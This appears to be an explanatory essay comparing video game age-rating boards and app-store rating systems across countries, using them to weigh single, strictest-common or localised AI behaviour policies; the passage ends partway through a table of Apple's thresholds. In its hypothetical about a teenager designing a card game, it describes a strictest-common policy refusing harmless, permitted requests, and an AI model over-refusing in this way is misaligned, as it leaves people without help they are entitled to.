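# Should AI systems behave the same in every country? Evidence from disagreements between game rating boards

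## What do game rating boards decide, and what does an AI behaviour policy decide?

A game rating board decides which ages a video game is suitable for in its territory. The United States and Canada share one board (ESRB), most of Europe shares another (PEGI), and Germany, Japan, Australia, South Korea and Brazil each have their own. A publisher that sells a game worldwide therefore receives several ratings for it, and these often differ.

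Companies that build AI systems face a related choice. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers people in most countries, and its developer writes rules about what it should do, say and refuse. Those rules could be the same everywhere or vary by country. Rating boards have dealt with a version of this problem for three decades, and they publish their decision on each game, so anyone can see where they disagree.

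### The case of *Balatro*

In *Balatro*, a card game released in February 2024, players score points by assembling poker hands. The game uses poker's cards, chips and hand names, but there is no betting. The ESRB rated it E10+, meaning suitable from age ten, and its *Balatro* entry includes the label "Gambling Themes" and a note that the game "does not include making wagers". Germany's board, the USK, rated it 12 and also attached a label, according to GamesMarket's *Gambling mechanics in games*. Australia's board reportedly rated it M, for Mature, according to a headline in Stevivor's *Balatro’s LocalThunk lashes out at PEGI over 18+ rating*. Apple, which runs its own rating system, listed it at 17+ for frequent simulated gambling, according to Family Gaming Database.

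PEGI gave Balatro three different ratings in a year. The game started at PEGI 3, the lowest. Soon after launch, PEGI raised the rating to 18, the highest, and several console stores stopped selling the game for a while, as PC Gamer's *Poker-themed deckbuilder Balatro gets delisted from some stores* reported. PEGI's criteria at the time required an 18 for gambling content. The publisher of the boxed edition appealed, and in February 2025 PEGI's Complaints Board lowered the rating to 12, Kerr (2025) reported for the trade site Game Developer. In a statement that GamesMarket quotes, the board accepted that the game explains poker hands but found "mitigating fantastical elements".

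PEGI had earlier been stricter about such arguments. In a 2022 appeal on PEGI's published case list, the publisher of the text adventures *80 Days* and *Overboard!* argued that the setting of the gambling scenes should count in its favour. PEGI kept the 18 rating because the game in effect taught players the rules of a casino game. A year earlier, in a case about an execution-style killing in *Ruined King*, it had ruled that context plays no part in applying a criterion. New Zealand's censors do weigh context. *Game on*, the Classification Office's guide for parents, lists every game in the *Assassin's Creed* series as PEGI 18, but puts the series at R13 to R16 in New Zealand because the historical setting and dramatised action soften the violence.

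At least part of the disagreement between boards comes from how they write and interpret their rules. After the appeal, the ESRB, USK and PEGI ratings for *Balatro* were within two years of one another (10, 12 and 12). PEGI's own ratings had varied by fifteen years of age within twelve months, and European opinion about playing cards is unlikely to have changed that much. PEGI also serves more than 35 countries, so its 18 rating was never the considered view of any one of them. Other disagreements may well reflect deeper differences between countries. Benson (2023), in a guide for the Epic Games Store, wrote that age ratings in one region mirror those in another. That claim is too strong for *Balatro*, and testing how far it holds in general would require comparing ratings across many games.

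### Who runs the boards, and who has to obey them

The American games industry founded ESRB in 1994, and ESRB describes itself as a non-profit, self-regulatory body. At least three trained raters agree on the rating of a boxed game. They work from what the publisher discloses and do not play the game through first, though staff test many games after release. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the system is voluntary, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law may not restrict the sale of violent games, so in American law the rating is only advice. But a publisher that wants to release a game on a console has to get a rating, because every console manufacturer requires one. Some shops require one too, and ESRB notes that members of its retail council agree not to sell M-rated games to customers under 17 without a parent's permission. According to the Federal Trade Commission,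 shops stop 87% of unaccompanied children who try to buy them.

Japan's CERO is also a non-profit with roots in the industry. Its ratings are advice for buyers, except that retailers sell games in the top category, Z, only to adults.

PEGI is harder to classify because the legal force of its ratings varies by country. A federation of games companies developed the system, which replaced several national schemes in 2003. A Belgian not-for-profit company now manages it, according to PEGI. The games are rated by a Dutch institute, NICAM, and Britain's Games Rating Authority, whose staff do play the games, according to the notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026). In Great Britain, a shop that sells a PEGI 12, 16 or 18 game to a younger customer breaks the law, while the 3 and 7 ratings are only advice (Trading Standards Wales, *Video recordings and games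 for sale and hire*). The duty covers discs and cartridges. The government considered extending it to online games in 2019, but Taylor Wessing, a law firm, found that no change had followed, since most publishers already complied voluntarily. In Belgium, by contrast, using PEGI was common practice but not mandatory, according to Osborne Clarke's comparison of seven countries, *Video Game Age Ratings in Online Retail* (2019). PEGI (2026) included "Legal grounding for PEGI?" in a list of open issues at the end of a June presentation.

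In Germany, games companies set up the rating body, USK, voluntarily, but a representative of the federal states takes part in every classification and issues the rating. USK describes the rating as "a sovereign act of administration" that a publisher can legally challenge. A shop that sells a 12-rated game to a ten-year-old risks a fine of up to €50,000, but USK says the law leaves parents free to decide what their children play at home. Online games fall under a separate treaty between the states. According to USK, a company can comply with it by, for example, showing material rated 16 only between 10 pm and 6 am, or by putting it behind a technical barrier such as an age check.

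In Australia, the Classification Board rates games under a federal Act of 1995, and the states and territories enforce its decisions, according to a report by the Parliament of Australia. The lower categories (G, PG and M) are advisory. Shops may not sell an MA 15+ game to a child under 15 unless a parent or guardian is present, and may not sell an R 18+ game to any child, according to Australian Classification's *Computer games and classification* (2019). The Board can also refuse a game classification, which makes it illegal to sell.

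South Korea's GRAC is a public body created by the country's games statute, and with some exceptions, a company needs a rating before it may distribute a game there. Brazil's Ministry of Justice runs ClassInd (short for "indicative rating" in Portuguese), whose main purpose is to guide parents.

### Describing, setting an age, and banning

People tend to speak of "the rating" as one decision, but a board can make three, and they call for different kinds of argument.

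A board first describes what is in a game using content descriptors, which are labels for kinds of content such as realistic violence or simulated gambling. ESRB has more than thirty of them and PEGI has eight. Descriptions can be plainly wrong, and boards can correct them when they learn new facts. For example, PEGI reports that in 2020 it raised the age rating of the farming game *Stardew Valley* from 7 to 12 after a review found blackjack and slot machines that nobody had disclosed at submission.

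The board then sets a threshold, the lowest age at which the country accepts that kind of content. Facts help less with this decision. Since June 2026 PEGI has given at least a 16 to any newly submitted game that sells "paid random items", such as loot boxes or packs of player cards whose contents the buyer cannot see in advance. PEGI chose 16 even though the academics it consulted had pointed out that there was no hard evidence of harm, according to Better Internet for Kids. That can be reasonable, because someone has to choose a number before the evidence is in, and two careful boards could choose different ones. The change also addresses an earlier complaint by LocalThunk, the developer of *Balatro*, reported by Stevivor, that football games selling such packs were rated 3 while a game with no purchases in it was rated 18. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, expects many sports titles to get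 higher ratings under the new rule.

Banning a game for adults is a much larger step, and it needs a justification unrelated to children. Australia's classification code opens with the principle that adults should be able to "read, hear, see and play what they want" (Australian Government, 2023). The Board refuses a game when it offends against "the standards of morality, decency and propriety generally accepted by reasonable ...", a ground that Australian Classification quotes in its record of one refused title. Refusal has milder consequences in Germany. According to the USK, when it refuses a rating, the publisher may still release the game to adults, but the authorities could later put it on a list of restricted media or seize it.

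The boards hardly differed in how they described *Balatro*, since everyone could see the poker hands. They differed over the threshold, and none of them wanted to keep the game from adults. Adults still lost access when stores removed it because its rating had changed. Similarly, few shops will carry games that ESRB rates Adults Only, as the Classification Office points out. Private sellers can turn an age rating into a ban even when nobody has decided to keep a game from adults.

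### What a behaviour policy is

A behaviour policy is a developer's written rules for what its AI system should do, refuse and say. OpenAI publishes its policy, the Model Spec, and explains how it works in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Model Spec contains a small set of hard rules that no user or business customer can override, mostly prohibitions on things like helping to build a bomb. It also contains a larger set of defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else, so an assistant that is polite by default will insult a user who asks for a roast.

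Writing a rule down does not make a model follow it. Developers have three main ways to get it there.

- **Training.** The developer has the model answer large numbers of requests, scores the answers against the policy and adjusts the model so that answers of the approved kind become more likely. The rule then travels with the model wherever it runs. The process is inexact: OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind the document, and that a model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and go astray in new situations.
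- **Standing instructions.** These are text, usually known as a system message, that the company places ahead of the user's conversation. Staff can rewrite it in minutes, and can send one version to users in France and another to users in Japan.
- **Filters.** These are separate programs that check a request or a finished answer and block it if it matches a forbidden category. A company can switch one on for a single country, much as a game store practises geoblocking, which means switching off a feature or item for users in particular places.

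Rules that differ by country are therefore easiest to add as instructions or filters. They can also be trained into the model, but it then has to learn both the rule and where it applies.

A rating board's three decisions have rough counterparts in an AI behaviour policy. An assistant can add a warning to an answer, which resembles a content descriptor. It can withhold more from users under 18, for whom OpenAI has separate principles, which resembles an age threshold. A hard rule resembles a ban because it also applies to adults.

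The comparison has limits. A board judges a finished game without changing it, whereas a behaviour policy shapes answers that are written only when someone asks for them. The volume also differs. Better Internet for Kids reports that PEGI's system used to issue around 1,500 licences a year and now issues about that many a day. A popular assistant produces far more answers than that every minute, too many for a panel to review individually. Finally, a board is somewhat independent of the publisher whose game it rates, whereas an AI developer writes the policy, applies it to its own product and mostly decides for itself whether the product complies.

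### Three ways to write the policy

Suppose that in late 2024 a 14-year-old asked an AI assistant to help design a card game with poker scoring and no betting. Suppose also that the assistant's developer wanted its policy to take account of the ratings for *Balatro*, which was rated 10 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 18 in the PEGI countries.

Under a *single worldwide policy*, the developer applies one set of rules in every country. If it set the age at 12, the teenager would get help in Ohio, Hamburg and Madrid, and the developer would be overruling PEGI in Madrid.

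A *strictest-common policy* is also one policy for the whole world, but for each kind of content the developer adopts the strictest rule in any country it serves instead of choosing its own threshold. The system would refuse the teenager in all three places, and in Ohio it would do so because of a European criterion that PEGI set aside for this same game a few months later. In Ohio and Hamburg that would be an over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless, permitted request.

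A *localised policy* has rules that differ by country. Under such a policy, the assistant would help a teenager in Ohio or Hamburg but decline in Madrid, provided it could determine the teenager's location. A developer that localises would normally keep a *common floor* of rules that no local version may change, such as the rule against helping with bombs.

The reason rating boards disagree determines which of these options their disagreement supports and what drawbacks each would have. If they disagree because their publics hold different and lasting views about children, violence or gambling, that is a reason to localise. If they disagree because one rulebook treats every poker hand as gambling, a localised policy would copy a drafting accident into the assistant's behaviour in some countries, and a strictest-common policy would extend it to all the others. The disagreement over *Balatro*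 looks much more like the second case, but it is only one game, and a conspicuous one.

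## How far do rating boards disagree, and over what?

Rating boards largely agree about which games are milder and which are harsher. They agree less about the age at which a given kind of game becomes acceptable, and their sharpest conflicts concern sex, realistic warfare and, since 2023, loot boxes. Only some of this disagreement is moral. Two boards with identical values can still rate a game differently if they use different age categories, collect information differently or work under different laws.

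### Counting the disagreements

Dogruel and Joeckel (2013), in *Video game rating systems in the US and Europe*, compared the age ratings that the ESRB, PEGI and the USK gave the same games. They took the 50 top-selling titles in Europe and in the United States for 2008 to 2010. Many titles appeared on more than one list, which left 186 according to the body of the paper and 182 according to its abstract. Their table includes 186 ratings from the ESRB, 176 from PEGI and 173 from the USK.

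Researchers sorted each board's categories from youngest to oldest and calculated rank correlations between the boards. A rank correlation of 1 means two boards put the games in exactly the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was .946 for the ESRB and PEGI, .869 for the USK and the ESRB, and .860 for the USK and PEGI.

Those correlations are high, but a rank correlation compares only the order in which boards place games, so it doesn't fall when one board is stricter throughout. Suppose one board rates four games 3, 7, 12 and 16, and another rates them 7, 12, 16 and 18. For n games without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a game's positions in the two orders. Both boards put the games in the same order, so every d is zero and the correlation is exactly 1, even though the boards disagree about every age. A twelve-year-old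 may play three of the games under the first board but only two under the second. If the second board swapped its ratings for the last two games, the orders would differ and the correlation would drop to 0.8.

Most of the best-sellers were also easy to rate. Each board put about half of them in its lowest widely used category and between a fifth and just over a quarter in its highest. Two boards' ratings can correlate strongly because both boards rate party games low and shooters high, even if they disagree about many of the games in between.

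Dogruel and Joeckel therefore also worked out what share of the best-sellers each board would let a child of a given age play.

| Child's age | USK | PEGI | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 47% | 0% |
| 8 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| 11 | 61% | 55% | 60% |
| 12 | 68% | 67% | 60% |
| 14 | 68% | 67% | 74% |
| 16 | 76% | 78% | 74% |
| 17 | 76% | 78% | 100% |
| 18 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The largest gaps in this table, at ages five and 17, are the least interesting because they come from where the age categories start, and each closes a year later. At five, the ESRB column shows zero because the researchers treated its E category ("Everyone") as starting at six, and none of the best-sellers was in its preschool category. At 17, the same column reaches 100% because the ESRB's M category starts at 17, while the top category in Europe starts at 18.

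The smaller gaps in the middle are more informative because the stricter board changes with age. The USK would let an eight-year-old play 61% of the best-sellers and the ESRB only 51%, but by 14 the ESRB is the more permissive board. Dogruel and Joeckel conclude that the ESRB concentrates on protecting children under 13 and the USK on protecting teenagers. Germany deserves its reputation for strictness only in how it rates games for teenagers. The USK refused to rate two of the best-sellers, *Army of Two* and *Gears of War 2*, so its column stops at 99%.

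The researchers found a similar pattern in a much larger count of games released since 2005 for five consoles and handhelds. Of the games the ESRB had rated, 93% were open to a 13-year-old, compared with 87% for the USK and 85% for PEGI. This count is a weaker test because the boards had not rated the same games.

Dogruel and Joeckel compared how different boards rated children's favourite games, using survey answers from 400 German and 344 American pupils aged 12 and 13. Among the Germans who named any favourites, 25% had at least one that the USK considered unsuitable for their age. The figure would have been 24% under PEGI's ratings and 16% under the ESRB's. Among the Americans, it was 28% under the ESRB's ratings and would have been 34% under the USK's and 32% under PEGI's, though these American gaps could be due to chance. The comparison makes the ESRB look slightly more lenient than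 it is, because the researchers did not count a game rated 13 as unsuitable for a twelve-year-old.

Dogruel and Joeckel think that the boards differ less in how they rate particular games than in which age categories they use. That fits the ESRB and PEGI, which use different categories but rank games in nearly the same order. It fits the USK and PEGI less well, because their rank correlation was the lowest of the three pairs even though they use almost the same ages and gave similar shares of games to each category. Each board must have rated some games more strictly than the other did, and these differences roughly cancelled out in the totals.

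These data are old, but a more recent study covers apps. In *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!*, Sun, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared the age ratings that Google's app store displayed for 9,453 apps in Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and judged them inconsistent for 19.25% of the apps. In one case the store showed PEGI 12 in Australia and USK 16 in Germany, although USK 16 allows realistic violence and consistently explicit language and PEGI 12 does not. The sample included only apps whose audience is or includes children, and it left out everything the ESRB rates M or above, so the result applies to fairly mild software and not to shooters. Neither study includes Japan, South Korea or Brazil.

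### Violence, swearing and sex

An age rating combines many judgements into one number, while content descriptors report them separately. Dogruel and Joeckel checked how often PEGI and the ESRB attached corresponding descriptors to the same 172 best-sellers. They merged some of the ESRB's descriptors into broader groups to match PEGI's.

| ESRB descriptor | Games that carried it | Of these, games with PEGI's descriptor for violence or language |
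|---|---|---|
| Intense violence | 32 | 32 |
| Blood (merged group) | 57 | 57 |
| Violence | 37 | 34 |
| Cartoon violence | 29 | 11 |
| Strong language (merged group) | 36 | 31 |
| Milder language (merged group) | 45 | 14 |

The boards hardly differed over severe content, but the ESRB labelled mild content and PEGI mostly did not. They seem to disagree about what is worth mentioning to parents. A European parent who sees no language descriptor on a box therefore cannot conclude that the game contains no swearing.

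For sexual content, by contrast, statistical tests found no relationship between the two boards' labels. PEGI gave its sex descriptor to only five of the games, and only one of those five also had an ESRB descriptor for sexual content. Dogruel and Joeckel attribute this to different standards. They write that Europeans tolerate partial nudity even in children's programmes and do not think a kiss between clothed adults needs a label.

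Five games are too few for such a test to detect much, so the finding of independence is weaker than it sounds. Still, the small overlap is odd, because the ESRB labels sexual content much more readily than PEGI does. If the ESRB were merely stricter, it should have labelled all five of the games that PEGI labelled, but it labelled only one. Either the boards were looking for different things or one of them made mistakes.

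### Different age categories

Even if every board agreed that a game was suitable from age 14, they would publish different ratings, because most of them have no category that starts at 14. Hamid and Shiratuddin (2018), in *Age Classification of the Existing Digital Game Content Rating System*, listed the categories of ten rating systems. They found 37 labels, which they reduced to 14 categories by grouping those with the same meaning. Only one age, 18, appeared in all ten systems. The table below uses their list and assumes that each board rounds up to its next available age.

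| Board | Ages it can assign from 12 upwards | Its rating for a game suitable from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| ClassInd (Brazil) | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 14 |
| CERO (Japan) | 12, 15, 17, 18 | 15 |
| GRAC (South Korea) | 12, 15, 18 | 15 |
| Classification Board (Australia) | 15, 18 | 15 |
| PEGI (much of Europe) | 12, 16, 18 | 16 |
| USK (Germany) | 12, 16, 18 | 16 |
| ESRB (United States and Canada) | 13, 17, 18 | 17 |

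Boards that agreed completely on moral questions would still give four different ratings, spanning three years. If some boards rounded down, the spread would be wider, with the ESRB choosing 13 and PEGI 12.

A dispute in Australia shows how easily people mistake these disagreements for something more serious. In January 2013 Australia introduced a new classification system for games, with an adults-only category. A few months later Elizabeth Handsley, a law professor who led the Australian Council on Children and the Media, complained that Australian teenagers could buy violent games that other countries considered too extreme for them. According to *Games ratings losing the battle?* (2013), more than two thirds of the 23 games rated MA 15+ under the new system had stricter ratings overseas. Children and Media Australia's *SA Attorney-General dissatisfied with new games classification* reported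 that South Australia's Attorney-General, John Rau, made the same complaint about more than a dozen games and asked for scrutiny of the Classification Board.

But neither PEGI nor the ESRB has a 15 rating. A European rater who agreed completely with the Australian rating of one of these games would have to choose between 12 and 16, and an American rater between 13 and 17. A careful rater would probably choose the higher number. An 18 from PEGI would be evidence that the Australian board was more lenient, but a 16 could result from PEGI having no 15. The complaint also started with games that Australia had put in one category, so it could not show how often Australia was the stricter country.

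Hamid and Shiratuddin suggest that a country's age categories reflect its priorities. They see a sign of special concern for younger children in the American and Brazilian systems, the only ones with a category that starts at ten. That may be right for the ESRB, since it fits the figures for eight-year-olds above, but inferring priorities from age categories is doubtful as a general method. Most boards say they base their ages on theories of child development, and no such theory could justify choosing 15 over 16.

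### Different procedures, and mistakes

Boards also learn about games in different ways. According to Dogruel and Joeckel, a USK tester plays the game and records footage, and then a panel that includes members from churches, political parties and the industry decides the rating. PEGI and the ESRB start from a questionnaire that the publisher fills in. Different procedures can produce different ratings even when the raters want the same thing.

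Rating procedures can produce different results even within one country, where national values cannot explain the difference. *QwenSafe* (2026), a paper about identifying content descriptors with AI models, points out that the same app in the same country can carry very different descriptors on iPhones and Android phones because developers answer a different questionnaire for each store. For one game, Android's store gave simulated gambling and in-game purchases as the reasons for the rating, while Apple's cited sexual content and nudity, alcohol and tobacco, and mature themes, among other things.

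Loot box labels show how large such effects can be. In April 2020 the ESRB and PEGI announced nearly the same label for games that sell random items, with definitions that matched in substance. The label did not affect the age rating, so the boards could disagree only about whether a game contained loot boxes. In *Beneath the label*, Xiao (2023) collected all the games that either board had labelled and found that 60.6% of them lacked the other board's label. Most of the mismatches arose because PEGI had labelled many older games retroactively, which the ESRB refused to do. On a fairer count, the figure fell to 16.1%. Xiao also identified five cases in which a board had failed to notice the loot boxes, though the boards admitted only two of them.

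The problem then largely went away for new games. Xiao (2024), in *Is loot box presence in video games being correctly and consistently labelled?*, checked every decision that the ESRB, PEGI and the USK made in 2023 about a game with loot boxes. The ESRB and PEGI had labelled all of the games correctly, and the USK seemed to have missed two. The earlier 60.6% was mostly the result of an administrative decision about old games, rather than different attitudes to gambling in America and Europe.

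Mistakes are more common where nobody at a board looks at each game. Since September 2024, Australia has required at least an M rating (recommended for ages 15 and up) for games with loot boxes, and an R 18+ rating for games with simulated gambling. A year later, a team led by Marcus Carter checked the most popular games in the app stores. The University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) reported that the Australian rating was wrong for 20% of the top 100 games in Apple's store and 48% of those in Google's. Comparing these ratings with foreign ones would show plenty of disagreement, but an unknown part of it would disappear if the stores followed Australian law.

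Procedural differences and mistakes are not evidence of moral disagreement. Raw counts of mismatched ratings, such as Sun and colleagues' figure of one in five, include them, which makes the other causes harder to measure.

### Different laws, and the case of loot boxes

Electronic Arts sells packs of player cards in its annual football game, formerly called *FIFA* and now *EA Sports FC*. For years the series had the lowest USK rating, 0. A change in German law then required the USK to consider "gambling-like mechanisms" in its age ratings from January 2023. The next edition, *EA Sports FC 24*, got a 12 in Germany. The ESRB still rated it E and PEGI still rated it 3, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot box State of Play 2023* (2023). Xiao's check of the 2023 decisions suggests that the USK had adopted an unspoken rule of giving every game with loot boxes at least a 12.

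PEGI has since gone further than Germany. The criteria it introduced in June 2026 concern how a game makes money and keeps players coming back, which had not affected the age before:

- **Limited offers.** A game that sells things for a limited time or in limited quantity gets at least a 12. If the game has spending switched off until a parent enables it, the minimum drops to 7, according to Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update* (2026).
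- **Paid random items.** The default of 16 can rise to 18 depending on how the game implements them and how risky they are, according to Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026).
- **Tradable digital tokens.** A game gets an 18 if players need NFTs, a kind of digital token recorded on a blockchain, in order to play and can trade them in the game.
- **Pressure to return.** PEGI now considers daily quests, login streaks and battle passes whose rewards expire. It also considers whether players lose things they have already earned if they stay away.
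- **Unrestricted communication.** PEGI also considers whether players can contact one another without any limits.

The ESRB told a trade publication that it had no plans to raise ratings for loot boxes and similar features, according to TechSpot's *ESRB won't adopt Europe's stricter loot box rating*. So a new football game with paid player packs and nothing else of concern would now get an E in the United States, a 12 in Germany if the USK keeps to its apparent rule, an M in Australia and a 16 in most of Europe, even though nobody disputes what the game contains.

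The timing suggests that this disagreement comes from changes in rating rules rather than a deep cultural divide. *EA Sports FC 26*, which came out before the new criteria, had a PEGI 3. The same design submitted after June 2026 gets at least a 16, and PEGI planned to start reclassifying some existing games in October. European parents' views did not change that much over one summer. In Germany, similar rules have raised the ratings of about one in three affected games, according to Lewis Silkin, and that change also took effect on a fixed date, set by statute. The ratings show when an institution acted and how much caution it chose, but they provide little evidence of whether Americans and Germans differ over children and gambling.

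Other laws do express a moral judgement. In 2013 Dogruel and Joeckel wrote that Germany required Nazi symbols to be removed from games, as it did for other media. This requirement came out of German history, and a foreign company that ignored it would have misunderstood the country it was selling to. Germany changed its practice for games in 2018, though Germans presumably disapproved of the symbols as much as before. So even a law with a clear moral source can change in scope while the values behind it stay the same.

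A law can also stop a country from acting on its values. Legislators in Indianapolis, Michigan and California tried to make age ratings binding on shops. Dogruel and Joeckel report that courts blocked every such law because the authorities had not shown a compelling interest or because the laws were too broad or vague. Constitutional law therefore keeps American ratings voluntary, although some legislators evidently wanted binding ratings like Germany's.

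Interpreting a difference in law requires knowing why the law exists. A legislature's considered decision, made in public and kept for decades, is decent evidence of what a country values. A recent rule about a new product is weaker evidence, and a constitutional barrier may reflect a different value, such as a commitment to free speech.

### Different values

The strongest sign of a moral difference is a reversal, where one board considers game A worse than game B and another considers B worse than A, or at least sees a large gap where the first sees none. Different age categories can shift ratings or merge neighbouring ones, but they cannot easily produce either of these patterns. The ratings that Dogruel and Joeckel give for games from two popular series are a nearly perfect example. *Call of Duty 2* is a war game, and *The Sims 2* simulates the lives of ordinary households.

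| Game | ESRB | PEGI | USK |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Call of Duty 2* | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| *The Sims 2* | 13 | 7 | 0 |

The ESRB put the two games in the same category, while the USK put them at opposite ends of its scale. A general difference in strictness could not explain this, because the USK was five years stricter than the ESRB about one game and thirteen years more lenient about the other, *The Sims 2*. The ESRB's descriptors for *The Sims 2* included sexual themes, PEGI labelled it for violence, and the USK did not restrict it by age. The ratings for *The Sims 3* were somewhat closer, at 13 from the ESRB, 12 from PEGI and 6 from the USK.

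Dogruel and Joeckel themselves raise a rival explanation. Violent games sell far better than sexual ones, so a board set up by the industry has a financial reason to rate violence leniently. But if this were the only reason for the pattern, the pattern should appear only in games.

Films show the same pattern across many more countries. Price, Palsson and Gentile studied how national film boards rated over 1,000 films. They took their measures of each film's content from two review companies, Screen It and Kids in Mind, rather than from the boards' own descriptions. The United States and the Asian countries gave the most weight to sex when deciding on a mature rating. The Scandinavian countries gave the least weight to sex and the most to violence. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the least weight to violence and the most to profanity. The researchers find the American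 approach puzzling because the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence. If boards followed only the evidence about harm, their weights should be similar everywhere.

Follows reports a compatible result in *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, which covers 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023 and ratings from 44 countries. The correlation between a film's sexual content and its age rating was 0.28 in France and Germany, 0.44 in the United Kingdom and 0.53 in Ireland. For violence, the correlation was 0.72 in Finland and 0.71 in Sweden but only 0.38 in Italy. A low correlation may mean that a country is relaxed about the content, but it can also arise because the board gives nearly every film the same rating or because other content determines the rating. These alternatives do not easily explain the regional clustering on violence, where Denmark's correlation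 of 0.68 is just below those of Finland and Sweden.

Average age limits can differ widely between countries, but they are not necessarily a measure of national values. Leenders and Eliashberg (2011), in *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings*, calculated these averages for mainstream, mostly Hollywood films shown in nine countries between 1996 and 2000. For the 93 films they could compare between the United States and France, the average limits were 14.0 and 1.6 years. The gap remained when they kept only films with the same running time in both countries, so cuts for the French market do not account for it.

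Much of the difference may still come from the countries' rating categories. The researchers counted the American PG rating as an age limit of 10, but France had no rating between "everyone" and 12. A film that raters in both countries thought best for children over nine could therefore count as a 10 in America and a 0 in France. In Italy, which had the second-lowest average, the lowest age limit was 14.

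Leenders and Eliashberg also tried to separate the effect of culture from the effect of how each board works. In their statistical model, boards that included experts such as psychologists set limits about eight years lower than boards without them. Larger boards were somewhat stricter. Whether the industry had a say made no clear difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that commercial interests explain American ratings. But of the nine countries, only France and Italy had experts on their boards, so the model cannot separate the effect of having experts from the effect of being French or Italian, or of having no category for young children. The cultural estimates are equally fragile, because the model includes six national characteristics and only nine countries.

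Individual films are more informative than the averages. *Godzilla* had an age limit of 13 in the United States, 10 in Australia and 11 in Sweden. The romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding* had a limit of 13 in the United States and 15 in Australia, but was open to all ages in Sweden. Australia considered the comedy less suitable for children than the monster film, while Sweden took the opposite view. Two films prove little, but they fit what Price and colleagues found about Scandinavia.

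In Leenders and Eliashberg's film data, average age limits ranged from under 2 in France to about 8 in Spain, 11 in Sweden and 13 in the United Kingdom. Even if differences in rating categories explain a good part of that range, these countries' boards were plainly not rating films the same way. Game ratings don't show such differences because all four countries now use PEGI, which gives a game the same age rating in each.

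## How does one questionnaire give a game a different rating in each country?

A phone game needs ratings from many boards on the day it goes on sale, but there are too many games for any board to examine first. Xiao reports that PEGI has called advance review "not at all practicable" for stores that receive thousands of new products a day. Several boards therefore run a joint system, the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), in which a developer fills in one questionnaire and software works out the ratings. Google's app store and Microsoft's Xbox store use it. Apple has a separate system built on a similar idea.

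### From one set of answers to many ratings

Developers can access the questionnaire only while submitting a game to a participating store. The questions cover violence, swearing, nudity, gambling and similar content. According to IARC's *FAQs*, a developer with little to declare can finish in a few minutes.

Software then scores the answers. The boards write the questionnaire together, but each programs its own scoring rules, so the same answers produce an ESRB rating under the ESRB's rules and a USK rating under the USK's. The software issues the ratings immediately, before anyone at a board has looked at the game.

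The store shows each user the rating for their country. In Xiao's example, the mobile game *Guns of Glory* was rated E10+ for American users of Google's store and PEGI 7 for Danish ones. IARC's notices about features such as in-game purchases, chat and location sharing do not vary by country, so the American and Danish pages both warned that the game sold random items.

The boards monitor ratings after release, and IARC sends any changes to the stores electronically. A developer who thinks a rating is wrong can ask the board to check it, and may have to supply video or a playable copy. If a board refuses to classify a game, Google removes it only in that board's territory, according to Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games and the ads served on both*.

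Developers pay nothing for IARC ratings because the stores pay IARC a licence fee. This keeps the system open to one-person studios, but it means that the money comes from the companies whose listings the boards are checking. IARC also has close ties to the boards. When Xiao sent complaints to the ESRB and IARC, the same person replied as president of the ESRB and chair of IARC.

Many countries, however, have no scoring rules of their own in the system, and until they join, their users see ratings based on thresholds chosen elsewhere. Google shows ESRB ratings across most of Latin America and PEGI ratings in Israel and Turkey. According to Microsoft's *XR-017 Title Ratings*, a guide for Xbox publishers, the Xbox store converts American ratings into Chilean ones, so a T (13 and over) becomes a 14+ and an M (17 and over) becomes an 18+. Users in India, China and Japan see a generic IARC rating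 on digital Xbox games, even though Japan has a well-established rating board. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia joined IARC in 2026, and the Saudi scale includes a category for ages 21 and over.

### The rule as a formula

IARC describes the boards' scoring rules only as "unique algorithms", but PEGI's new criteria give a good idea of what such a rule looks like. Each feature has its own minimum. Besides those for spending, Microsoft lists a 7 for daily quests, a 12 for punishing players who stay away, and an 18 for chat with no way to block or report people. A game with daily quests (7), limited-time offers (12) and paid random items (16) gets a 16, because the highest of its three minimums decides. In general:

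R(g, c) = max { T(d, c) : d is in D(g) }

Here D(g) is the list of content descriptors that apply to game g, T(d, c) is the threshold for descriptor d in country c, and R(g, c) is the game's rating in that country. A game with no descriptors gets the lowest category.

T depends on the country, c, but D does not. The developer describes the game once for all countries, which can differ only in the age they assign to each description.

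Because the formula uses the highest threshold, mild features don't add up to a higher rating. A game with ten features that each have a threshold of 12 still gets a 12. Context affects the rating only if it is written into a descriptor. For instance, the formula could not have accounted for the "fantastical elements" in *Balatro* unless the questionnaire had asked about them. A board can build in such exceptions by splitting a descriptor in two, as PEGI in effect does by treating limited-time offers differently when spending is off by default.

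Apple's system follows the formula, with a few exceptions. According to *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via ChatGPT to Protect Children from Age-Inappropriate Apps* (2024), the most mature content in an app set its rating under Apple's earlier version, so mild violence led to a 12+ and intense violence to a 17+. Apple has since changed its categories to 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ and 18+, but the same logic applies in its *Age ratings values and definitions*. In Australia and Vietnam, for example, an app gets the local rating if it has "at least one" of the listed descriptors.

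The main exception to the calculation is that Brazil's Ministry of Justice and South Korea's GRAC can each issue an official rating, which replaces Apple's. The Brazilian list also seems to contain a mistake, because it puts infrequent guns under both 10 and 16 but frequent guns under 12. Applied literally, the formula would rate an app with infrequent guns 16 and an app with frequent guns 12.

### Apple's thresholds in five places

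Apple has one default set of thresholds and separate ones for Australia, Brazil, South Korea and Vietnam. The table shows a selection.

| Content | Default | Australia | Brazil | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes | 9+ | 16+ | 18 | All ages | 12+ |
| Infrequent simulated gambling | 13+ | 18+ | 12 | 12+ | 16+ |
| Infrequent realistic violence | 13+ | 13+ | 12 | 12+ | 16+ |
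| Frequent realistic violence | 18+ | 18+ | 18 | 19+ | 18+ |
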